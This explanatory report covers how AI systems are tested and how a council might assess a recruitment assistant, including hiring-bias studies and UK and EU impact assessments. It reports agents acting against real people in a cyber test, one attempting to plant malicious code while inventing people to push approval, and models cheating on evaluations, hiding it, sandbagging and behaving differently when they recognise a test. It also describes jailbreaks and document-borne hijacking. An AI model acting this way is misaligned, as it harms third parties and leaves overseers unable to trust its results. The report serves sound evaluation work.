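A more troubling result came by accident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI had allowed internet access, switched off some filters and, in some runs, set the task up wrongly, so 10 in 122 doesn't measure how often this would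 happen in ordinary use.

In a safeguard test, testers act as attackers and measure how often they succeed or how much effort it takes. They look for "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that it should refuse. By December 2025 AISI had found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests in every system it had tested. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one leading system and over seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Those tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily, and AISI often found it much easier to get answers to other harmful requests. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, since capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack.

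Whether a model refuses a request can depend heavily on how the request is presented. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without a stated malicious purpose. CAISI also tests "agent hijacking", in which a hostile instruction in an email, calendar entry or document diverts an agent from its user's task. CAISI tried publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, though the model was less resistant to tailored attacks than American closed models were. This is one of the few security tests clearly relevant to the council's assistant, which would read hundreds of documents written by strangers.

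AISI studies AI users through surveys and experiments. A third of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Larger models were more persuasive on political issues, and some techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But when people used AI to research political questions, their knowledge improved about as much as it did with an ordinary internet search.

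### No failures in 300 attempts

Some of the most reassuring results are zeros, such as Opus 4.7's result on continuing sabotage. A zero is stronger evidence when the test included more attempts.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

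(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a system handling the council's 600 applications would make six errors on average. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no failures.

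AISI usually repeats each task ten times. If a model passes all ten, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 26% (the rule of three, which is rough for small numbers, gives 30%). Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are not 300 independent attempts, because a model that handles a task well once will probably do so again. AISI allows for this in its error bars by calculating a success rate for each task, then dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks.

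The rule is of little use for safeguard tests, because an attacker doesn't pick requests at random and will keep using whatever works. Three hundred failed attacks by one team would be little evidence that a cleverer team would also fail.

### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a model that fails might have succeeded if the testers had given it better tools or let it run longer. A capability score is therefore normally a lower bound on what the model can do.

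A model's measured capability can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. Models solved around 8% of the cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and none completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. The larger budget also made recent progress look about 60% faster, because newer models gain more from it. Attackers with enough money and time could get more out of a model than the testers did, especially as tokens get cheaper.

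Extra computing doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI suggests that a large budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. An assistant that judges job applications gets little feedback of that kind, so the council might gain little by paying for more computing.

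The lower bound also holds only if the model did not cheat. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI checked tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads the records of its published capability tests by hand, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the results. The reliability of the lower bound therefore depends on how well that check detects cheating. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an American non-profit testing organisation.

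A lower bound on a model's best performance doesn't guarantee that the model will ordinarily perform that well. Someone who gives the public version a short prompt may get much worse results than AISI did.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with two AISI co-authors, measured how well models can tell the difference. The researchers assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which were tests.

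The researchers scored the models by AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored highest in its family. Developers have released stronger models since, so the top score today may well be higher.

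These figures measure an ability that the researchers asked the models to use. Some models also consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

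The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect when reasoning models' output stated that they were being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests, which shows that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no reasoning about deliberately doing badly, though in a few cases models recognised the test and acted differently. By the rule of three, finding none in 2,700 records would put the rate below about 0.1%, but only for reasoning that appeared in the models' output and that AISI's software could detect.

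*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters more for some results than for others. A model can't complete a 32-step attack by pretending, so completing one demonstrates the capability. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model could be "sandbagging", or underperforming on purpose. Good behaviour is probably the weakest evidence, because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. Conversely, a model may do something harmful because it thinks the situation is fictional, and AISI still doesn't know how far Mythos 5 believed that in July.

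Li and colleagues' software, which works with any test written for Inspect, also measures how easy each test is to recognise as a test. Testers could use it to find the most obvious ones and make them more realistic.

### What the tests seldom cover

The city council would want to know how often its assistant makes mistakes, whether it treats groups of applicants differently, what it does with their personal data and whether its reasons are sound. Little of the published work addresses these questions. NIST's (2026) overview of CAISI's testing lists general capabilities, national security, Chinese models and the security of agents. AISI's blog, which covers its work up to October 2026, has a similar emphasis but also includes some research on users.

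Error rates in ordinary work get the most attention of the four. In February 2026, AISI published a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks, and its work on computing budgets included HealthBench. CAISI measures accuracy in mathematics and science, and has agreed to support testing of AI that the US federal government buys. These are useful exceptions, but neither a productivity gain nor a mathematics score measures the share of good applicants that a recruitment tool would miss.

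The tests almost never compare how models treat different groups of people. In early 2024, before its change of remit, AISI published a small demonstration of bias in a model's career advice. Since February 2025, its blog has listed no test of whether models treat people differently by race, sex, age or disability. The closest is RealityTest, which covers five languages but measures whether a system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks.

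The main exception on personal data is an international exercise from July 2025 that tested whether agents leak sensitive information. CAISI's work on hijacking is also relevant, since an attacker could use a hijacked agent to steal data. Neither would show the council whether the assistant uses more personal information than it needs, or how long the supplier keeps it.

Published tests address the quality of explanations only indirectly. AISI has studied whether models admit to cheating, whether their political claims are accurate, and how a user's phrasing affects sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It found that models often don't admit to cheating, which is a reason to doubt their accounts of their own conduct. But neither body appears to have published a test of whether the reasons a model gives for rejecting someone are the ones that produced the decision.

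## From a test score to a claim about one use

Published tests seldom cover what the council wants to know, so it would have to infer from someone else's test what would happen to its own applicants. Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. The same score can support one conclusion well and another badly. For example, passing a driving theory test is good evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but poor evidence that they can park.

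Two parts of validity matter here. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is named for, and external validity is whether the result holds in another setting.

Suppose the supplier tells the council that the model inside its assistant scored 95% on a public test of CV screening. To rely on that figure, the council would have to work its way down this list:

1. The model gave the right answer for 95% of the CVs in the test.
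2. The model is good at judging whether a CV meets a job's requirements.
3. The supplier's assistant, which uses that model, is good at it too.
4. The assistant will judge these 600 applicants well enough for this manager to rely on it.

Each statement claims more than the one before it. The second follows from the first only if the test has construct validity. The third may not follow from the second because of the assistant's instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools or a change of model. The fourth may not follow from the third because the applicants differ from the people in the test, or because of how the manager checks the results. If the council were 90% sure of each of the three steps, and the steps were independent, it should be only 73% sure of the conclusion.

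### Whether a test measures what its name says

Much of the public evidence about models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed those papers. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

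Two experts reading the same paper for the review agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and has little information about the private tests of state institutes. Still, a buyer who sees an unfamiliar benchmark in a sales brochure shouldn't assume that anyone has checked whether it tests what its name suggests.

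*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows how badly a test can mislead. The researchers wrote 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney and made 620 versions of them, varying only a passage about activities and interests that could hint at the candidate's ethnic background. Nine models compared pairs of CVs. When the researchers forbade ties, the models mostly picked whichever CV came first, and one group's selection rate was only 39% of another's, which would look like severe discrimination. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared.

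A reassuring result can be just as uninformative. When Chen and Xiao asked the models to shortlist candidates one at a time, most models shortlisted everyone, because every CV met all the essential requirements. A test that rejects nobody can't show who would be rejected more often when the council turns down nine applicants in ten.

The form of the question matters even when the test is otherwise sound. *Can AI Judge You?* compared six ways of asking a model to judge a CV, including a yes-or-no answer, a numerical score, a checklist of qualifications and a choice between two candidates. Numerical scores generally reflected real changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers, and the order of the CVs affected the comparisons. The council's assistant scores each application separately, so a test that compared pairs of CVs would be weak evidence about it, whether the result was good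 or bad.

### From the model to the assistant

The supplier's instructions can change the result in ways that are hard to predict. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to their hiring test, and only some combinations brought bias back. When three commercial models read a description of Meta as the employer and had to answer yes or no, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, and returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The council plans to interview 60 out of 600 people, or 10%, so its supplier might well write the same instruction.

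The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed one obvious possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description of itself.

Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably reduce bias either. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that models give to people in India, added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the instructions. This reduced bias in many models but increased it in some.

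Many products search a store of documents and pass only the best matches to the language model, so the search can introduce bias before the language model does anything. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) tested this search step by changing the gendered form of CVs. With one search model, the change shifted French CVs by 267 places when the query was short and by 122 when it was longer. Longer queries generally made rankings steadier, but their effect on which gender gained varied by model. A bias test of the language model would not detect these shifts, because the language model never receives the CVs that the search left out.

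Tools add more ways for a system to fail. Singapore AISI warns that they may return malformed output or stop working. For instance, if the software that extracts text from a two-column CV jumbles the dates, the model will judge the applicant on the wrong career history.

The model itself may also change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* ran the same test on three generations of OpenAI models. The 2023 model favoured White applicants, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026 showed no measurable gap. A supplier could have switched from one model to the next while keeping the same product name.

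Later stages of training may be part of the explanation. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports small demographic effects in hiring for models trained only on ordinary text. The effects are much larger in models trained further to follow instructions and human preferences, which favour women and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones. A developer could therefore alter a model's bias without noticeably changing its performance on other work. Monitoring for change over time is one of the CDDO's 11 principles for testing AI in government.

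### From the test's CVs to the council's applicants

Even if nothing about the assistant changes, its error rate can. Suppose it makes the wrong decision on 1% of standard CVs and on 9% of CVs with career gaps or foreign qualifications. If *q* is the share of CVs with gaps or foreign qualifications, the overall error rate is

1% × (1 − *q*) + 9% × *q* = 1% + 8% × *q*.

In the supplier's test, 95% of the CVs were standard and 5% were not. With that mix, the error rate was 1.4%. Among the council's applicants, 60% of CVs are standard and 40% are not, and the error rate is 4.2%. Based on the supplier's figure, the council would expect about 8 mistakes in 600 applications, but it would get about 25. Roughly 22 of those would be among the 240 applicants with career gaps or foreign qualifications.

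The mix of CVs can also reverse a comparison between products. A rival assistant that errs on 2% of both kinds of CV would do worse than the first assistant in the supplier's test, where the first errs on 1.4% of CVs, but better at the council, where the first errs on 4.2%. Their error rates are equal when one CV in eight has a gap or a foreign qualification.

The council can correct for this by asking for separate results for each kind of CV, as Singapore AISI recommends, and then putting its own mix into the formula. But the test needs enough CVs from the smaller group to estimate that group's error rate well. If the supplier tested 1,000 CVs, only 50 had gaps or foreign qualifications, so a 9% error rate means four or five mistakes. The true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 20%, which would put the council's overall rate between about 1.8% and 8.6%. The calculation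 also assumes that the error rate for foreign qualifications in general applies to those from the countries where the council's applicants studied. Even a better average wouldn't settle whether such a difference in error rates between groups is lawful.

Experiments in different countries suggest that the choice of candidates can affect a test's result. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote CVs without names for 100 jobs in Singapore. They added languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, making 4,100 CVs in all. The 18 models they tested tended to favour the Chinese and Caucasian men. Karvonen and Marks, who used American employers and only Black and White candidates, had found that models favoured women. The two experiments also used different models and different cues, so their results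 don't show how much of the disagreement is due to the country. Neither included Pakistani, Bangladeshi or Polish applicants, who might well apply to a British council.

Their findings on explanations also differ. Asking for reasons removed the gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, whereas Tan and colleagues found that it could widen the differences between groups. The council's assistant writes two sentences about each applicant, and it's hard to guess from this evidence whether that helps or hurts.

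Bias linked to names may still matter when a supplier deletes them, because models can infer a candidate's background from the rest of the CV. Chen and Xiao kept the stated languages identical on every CV, and the models still identified the candidate's background about 76% of the time. With the faintest hints, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. However, identifying a background doesn't mean a model will act on it. When the same models scored candidates out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points.

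That is negligible for most purposes. Tan and colleagues used a more sensitive measure, the share of jobs in which a group's CV got the highest score, so losing by a single point counted as losing. Neither measure quite fits the council, which will take the top 60 applicants. A small difference in scores would matter only to those close to the cut-off.

Finally, the manager's review may also change the error rate. A careful manager would catch some of the 25 mistakes, but the council can't just subtract those, because the assistant may also lead the manager to get other decisions wrong. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. Someone would have to test the manager and the assistant together to learn their combined error rate. In *Submission in response to the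 Call for Evidence*, Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025) made the broader argument to Parliament that accuracy and bias are often specific to a domain, and that continuing evaluation in the operational setting should be standard.

### What the guidance asks of testers

The international network's guidance of July 2026 deals mainly with the first step of the chain. NAAIMES asks testers to decide why they are testing before they start, to define precisely what they want to measure and what they are leaving out, and to explain how the tasks relate to real applications. It also asks them to consider whether they want to predict a real-world outcome or measure something more abstract, such as mathematical reasoning.

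Several NAAIMES rules guard against testers misleading themselves. A tester who keeps rewording the instructions until the score improves may only have found wording that suits those questions. To prevent this, NAAIMES recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five for early experiments, 70–80% of the total for adjusting the instructions and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. It calls reporting results on the questions used for tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also says that testers who use software to mark answers should compare a sample of the marks with human judgements, and warns that automatic marking can lead testers to test whatever is easy to mark.

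NAAIMES's guidance on external validity is to imitate the conditions of use as far as is practical. This can conflict with comparability, another of its aims, because identical instructions make models easier to compare, while a realistic test would use the product's own instructions. NAAIMES says the balance should depend on the purpose of the test. It also asks testers to record the model's version, host and settings, to report the uncertainty in their results, and to disclose when a model remarks that it is being tested.

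A supplier that followed all this would give the council a much better account of the model, but not of the assistant built on it. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI presents the guidance alongside posts from individual institutes that go further, and expects the network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

One of those posts, from Singapore AISI, is about testing whole systems. The institute wants testers to reach the system the same way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions. It also suggests how to decide what is good enough when no standard exists. Some failures are unacceptable however rare they are, and the developer must fix them and test again. For the rest, testers can compare the system with its previous version, with similar products or with people doing the same work.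 Comparing it with people would probably help the council most, because an error rate of 4.2% looks poor if the council's managers make mistakes on 2% of applications, but rather good if they make mistakes on 8%.

The French institute's post, as UK AISI summarises it, advises testers with little time or money to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. If the council would buy the assistant whatever the results, it could skip the test and save the money.

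The UK's Centre for AI Measurement is at an earlier stage. According to Crick, its call for evidence was open until 9 October 2026 and asked respondents what they cannot yet test, what stands in the way and where public support would help. The centre wanted answers from organisations that buy and use AI as well as from those that build or test it. The answers will help the centre decide which testing problems to tackle first.

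NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, about the launch on 10 November, lists work on defining what a test measures, quantifying uncertainty and producing reliable evidence of how systems perform in practice. NPL's *Getting the measure of AI* also calls for a shift from measuring models to measuring real-world impacts. This shift would take testers closer to the fourth statement on the council's list, but it is an aim and doesn't yet give assurance firms a method for running the test.

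### Results that do carry over

Despite these limits, a test can still be useful outside the setting where it was run. All evidence comes from some particular setting, and people often reason successfully from one setting to another. The difficulty is telling which results will hold in the new setting.

A test score usually supports a narrow claim better than a broad one. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, although some models had probably seen the questions in training. They were more doubtful about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning. Similarly, if a model correctly added up years of experience from the dates on CVs in a test, that would be decent evidence that it could do so for the council, at least for CVs with a similar layout, but only slight evidence that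 it could pick good customer-service staff.

Results also tend to carry over when the same cause operates in both settings. After fairness instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks used simple artificial examples to find one pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguished Black from White candidates and another that distinguished men from women. They then shifted each pattern to a neutral midpoint while the model judged real CVs. The gaps between groups usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5 points. The method worked for different employers, and even when the only clue to race was the name of a college.

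The likely reason is that the model represents race in much the same way whatever the clue, so a correction to that representation applies wherever the model uses it, whereas the rest of the prompt can weaken an instruction's effect. The correction did little damage to general knowledge, with scores on a standard test falling by less than half a percentage point in two models and by 3.7 points in the worst case. But it requires access to the model's internals, and Karvonen and Marks applied it only to open models. A supplier that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to apply it.

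Repeated findings also give some confidence. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested models from eight developers, with 24,024 pairs of applicants for each model. In the models released after 2023, any clear gap ran in the direction that Karvonen and Marks had found. A British council would have good reason to look for a gap in that direction first, but the Singaporean results give it a reason to look for the opposite gap as well.

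Bad test results for a model may carry over to the assistant more reliably than good ones. Any of the problems described above can keep the model's good performance from benefiting applicants, but a basic weakness will usually persist unless someone has addressed it. If a model can't recognise a Nigerian degree when the CV states it plainly, an assistant that uses the model will probably miss it too, unless the supplier has fixed the problem, perhaps by adding a table of equivalent qualifications. Singapore AISI regards public benchmarks as a possible starting point for testing a system. The council could use them to find where the model does worst, ask the supplier what it has done about it, and test that part of the assistant first.

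## The impact assessments that deployers make

A test would measure how the council's assistant performs on a set of applications. Before using it on real applicants, the council must also consider why it wants the assistant, who could lose out and what it will do about that. It records the answers in impact assessments, which document how a use may affect people and their rights and are normally made before deployment.

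Impact assessments are easy to confuse with the tests, audits and legal opinions they draw on. A tester runs the software and records what it does, and CDDO treats the results as evidence that still needs interpreting in context. An auditor, usually from outside the organisation, checks existing practice against a set standard. A lawyer who writes an opinion applies the law to facts the client supplies. The council may cite all of these in its impact assessment, but it remains responsible for the document and must decide whether to go ahead, change the plan or stop.

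### Data protection impact assessments

Private firms as well as public bodies must make a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before they use personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. This rule is in Article 35 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, which the official legislation website lists as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). They must always make one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. Scoring 600 job applicants probably qualifies. The regulator, the ICO, says in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* that the vast majority of AI uses will require a DPIA.

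A DPIA must describe the planned processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. The organisation must also take advice from its data protection officer (DPO), if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected where appropriate. The ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* divides the work into seven steps, from deciding whether a DPIA is needed to signing it off.

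For AI, the ICO also expects a DPIA to cover the system's margins of error, the degree of human involvement and any less risky alternatives the organisation rejected. It suggests comparing human and algorithmic accuracy. It also wants evidence that AI is a sensible way to solve a real problem, since "the mere availability of the technology" is not a good enough reason to use it.

Usually nobody outside the organisation checks its data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The organisation has to consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) only if the assessment finds a high risk that it can't reduce. The ICO then has eight weeks to respond, or up to 14 in complex cases, and can give advice, issue a warning, or limit or ban the processing. An organisation in a hurry therefore has a reason to rate the remaining risk as medium. If an organisation skips a required DPIA or does it badly,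 the ICO can fine it up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although it usually prefers to reprimand public bodies.

### Equality assessments

The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The government's guidance, *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023), confirms that the duty covers the internal functions, such as human resources, of bodies like councils and police forces. Private employers are generally outside the duty, though discrimination law still applies to them.

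Many public bodies show that they have met the duty by writing an equality assessment. The law doesn't require one in England, though the NHS's *Meeting your public sector equality duties* calls it good practice. Public bodies there must still consider equality properly and be able to prove that they did. In Wales, listed public bodies must assess how new policies may affect protected groups, according to *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2022) from the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator. The Scottish Human Rights Commission's *The Duty to assess and review policies and practices* describes a similar rule in Scotland.

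A public body has to consider equality before and during a decision, so a council that does so only after signing a contract is too late. Under the *Public Sector Equality Duty* guidance, officials should identify who the decision affects, gather evidence, check for unlawful or unequal effects, consider ways to reduce them and keep a record. The person who takes the decision must personally consider the results. Officials can't simply say that there is no evidence, but their effort to find some should be proportionate. The guidance describes a council that was closing a library and had compared the ethnicity of the library's users with that of library users elsewhere and of local residents. A court decided that the council didn't need to investigate further.

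Nobody has to approve an equality assessment in advance. The EHRC can investigate a public body and order it to comply, and people affected can ask a court to overturn the body's decision. Local Government Lawyer's *Watchdog to monitor how public bodies use AI* reported in 2022 that the EHRC planned to monitor about 30 public bodies for discrimination by technology.

### The two European methods

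The EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which also covers rights such as free expression and a fair trial. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), from the EU's rights agency, FRA, identifies decisions on public benefits and asylum as areas where AI can profoundly affect people's rights. According to *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the legal text, the duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private firms that provide public services. It also applies to private firms that use AI to check people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Lyon's city council would therefore have to make this assessment to use a recruitment tool, which is normally high-risk under the Act, but a supermarket in the city would not.

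The deployer must complete the assessment before first use. It has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the harm happens, including how it will handle complaints.

Of the subjects an impact assessment covers, only the risks of harm clearly call for test results. The deployer must take the provider's information into account when assessing those risks, and must then send the results of the impact assessment to the national authority that supervises AI products.

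This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, confirms that the new date applies to deployers as well as providers. Systems already on the market by then may remain exempt for longer unless their design changes significantly, although the Act as first adopted required those meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030.

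The Omnibus also lets deployers refer to relevant parts of their DPIA or copy them into the new assessment. That saves work but makes it easier to produce a second document that adds nothing to the first. The EU's AI Office must provide a template, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that the Commission planned to develop one during 2026.

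Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This change is more useful for testing, but according to the EUR-Lex text, deployers have no obligation to look for bias.

The penalty for a missing or poor assessment is uncertain. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching deployers' general duties under Article 26, but not for breaching Article 27, which requires the assessment. Any fine would therefore depend on each country's own rules, and countries can decide whether and how much to fine public bodies.

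The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a voluntary method called HUDERIA for assessing AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's AI committee adopted it in November 2024 to support the Council's treaty on AI, which the UK had signed that September. Countries that join the treaty must have ways to assess and manage AI's risks, but they don't have to use HUDERIA. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records that David Leslie, an organiser of the project behind HUDERIA, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers.

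A HUDERIA assessment begins with the context, including whether AI is suitable for the problem. The organisation then consults the people affected, assesses the risks, and plans how to reduce them and put right any harm. It repeats these steps as the system or its setting changes. It grades each risk by how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, how likely it is and whether anyone could reverse it. Reversibility matters in recruitment because the council can reconsider a rejected applicant until it fills the job, but can do much less afterwards. No outside body checks a HUDERIA assessment, and there is no penalty for not making one.

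### The council's two forms

The council has to complete a DPIA and, if it follows good practice, an equality assessment. Suppose a manager currently spends six minutes on each application, or 60 hours on 600. With the assistant's help, the council plans to allow two minutes each, or 20 hours.

The tables below take their fields from the ICO's and the government's guidance. "Published result" means a published model-level result could fill the field. "Own test" means the council would need to test its own system, sometimes together with the manager who uses it. "No test" means someone must supply a fact, a choice or a reason that no test could provide.

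**The council's DPIA**

| Field | The council's entry | What can fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a DPIA | The assistant scores people, and its scores affect who gets a job | No test |
| Use and storage of data | Applications go to the supplier and to the company that hosts the model; both delete them after six months | No test |
| Scope | 600 applicants; some CVs reveal health or religion | No test |
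| Context | Applicants need work and may not expect software to score them | No test |
| State of the technology | What the model can do, and known attacks on it | Published result |
| Purpose | To choose 60 people to interview for 12 posts | No test |
| Human involvement | A manager reads every application for two minutes; a trial shows how far the scores sway the decision | Own test |
| Margins of error | Share of strong applicants missed, with separate figures for CVs with career gaps or foreign qualifications | Own test |
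| Consultation | Views of recent applicants, a trade union and a disability group | No test |
| Necessity and alternatives | The assistant would save 40 hours; three screening questions on the form might save as much | No test |
| Comparison with people | The assistant's and managers' mistakes on the same past applications | Own test |
| Lawful basis and data minimisation | Legal basis for using the data; removal of names and addresses | No test |
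| Information and redress | A notice in the job advert; a second manager reconsiders a rejection on request | No test |
| Risk of unfair rejection | Likelihood and severity for each group of applicants | Own test |
| Risk of manipulation | How often an instruction hidden in a CV raises its score | Own test |
| Measures to reduce risks | Training for managers; random checks of low-scoring applications | No test |
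| Remaining risk | Error rates once the measures are in place | Own test |
| Advice, sign-off and review | The DPO's advice, a named director's approval, and a review if the supplier changes the model | No test |

**The council's equality assessment**

| Field | The council's entry | What can fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and decision-maker | Whether to buy and use the assistant; the head of human resources decides | No test |
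| People affected | Age, sex, race and disability of past applicants, from monitoring forms | No test |
| Existing evidence | Published hiring experiments on the same model | Published result |
| Views of those affected | Staff networks and local groups describe possible benefits and harms | No test |
| Effect on each group | Shortlisting rates by group on past applications | Own test |
| Disabled applicants | Whether the assistant marks down gaps caused by illness, or unusual CV formats | Own test |
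| Possible discrimination | Legal advice on whether the council can justify any gap | No test |
| Opportunity and good relations | Outreach to groups that seldom apply; an explanation of the process for staff | No test |
| Measures to reduce unequal effects | A manager reads CVs with career gaps before seeing the score | No test |
| Decision, record and review | Reasons for the decision, and a date to check the first round's results | No test |

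A published result could fill one of the 18 fields in the DPIA. Six need the council's own test, and no test can fill the other 11. Of the ten fields in the equality assessment, a published result could fill one, two need the council's own test and no test can fill the other seven. Across both forms, published results could fill two of the 28 fields, eight need the council's own tests and no test can fill the other 18.

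The count depends on how finely one divides the forms into fields. The ICO lists 11 kinds of harm to consider, from discrimination to identity theft. Giving each its own field would add more fields that need the council's own tests, but few, if any, that a published result could fill, because the likelihood and severity of these harms depend mostly on how the council uses the assistant. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider*, which is about automated decisions, similarly requires a DPIA to identify the risks of the organisation's own context.

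A test can still inform a "no test" field. If it shows that the assistant misses half of the strong applicants, the case for buying the assistant is much weaker. But a test can't show whether saving 40 hours is worth the risk, or whether the council should have tried the screening questions first.

The eight fields that need the council's own tests are also hard to fill well. Suppose 30 of 600 past applicants were disabled, and the council runs all 600 through the assistant, which shortlists 10%. An unbiased assistant would pick about three of the 30, but it would pick one or none about 18% of the time by chance. A single round is too small to show whether the assistant treats disabled applicants fairly. The council could combine several years of applications, or make matched versions of the same CV, as researchers do.

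Consultation can be difficult too, because the council doesn't yet know who will apply. The ICO suggests public consultation or targeted research in such cases. An organisation that rejects the views it hears, or its DPO's advice, must record why. Warwickshire County Council's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* has separate lines to record who approved the remaining risks, who accepted or overruled the DPO's advice, and who will keep the assessment under review.

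### How well organisations do them

Good figures on the quality of these assessments are scarce. The ICO recommends publishing DPIAs, but organisations don't have to, so outsiders mostly see the ones that organisations are happy to show and the ones that led to trouble.

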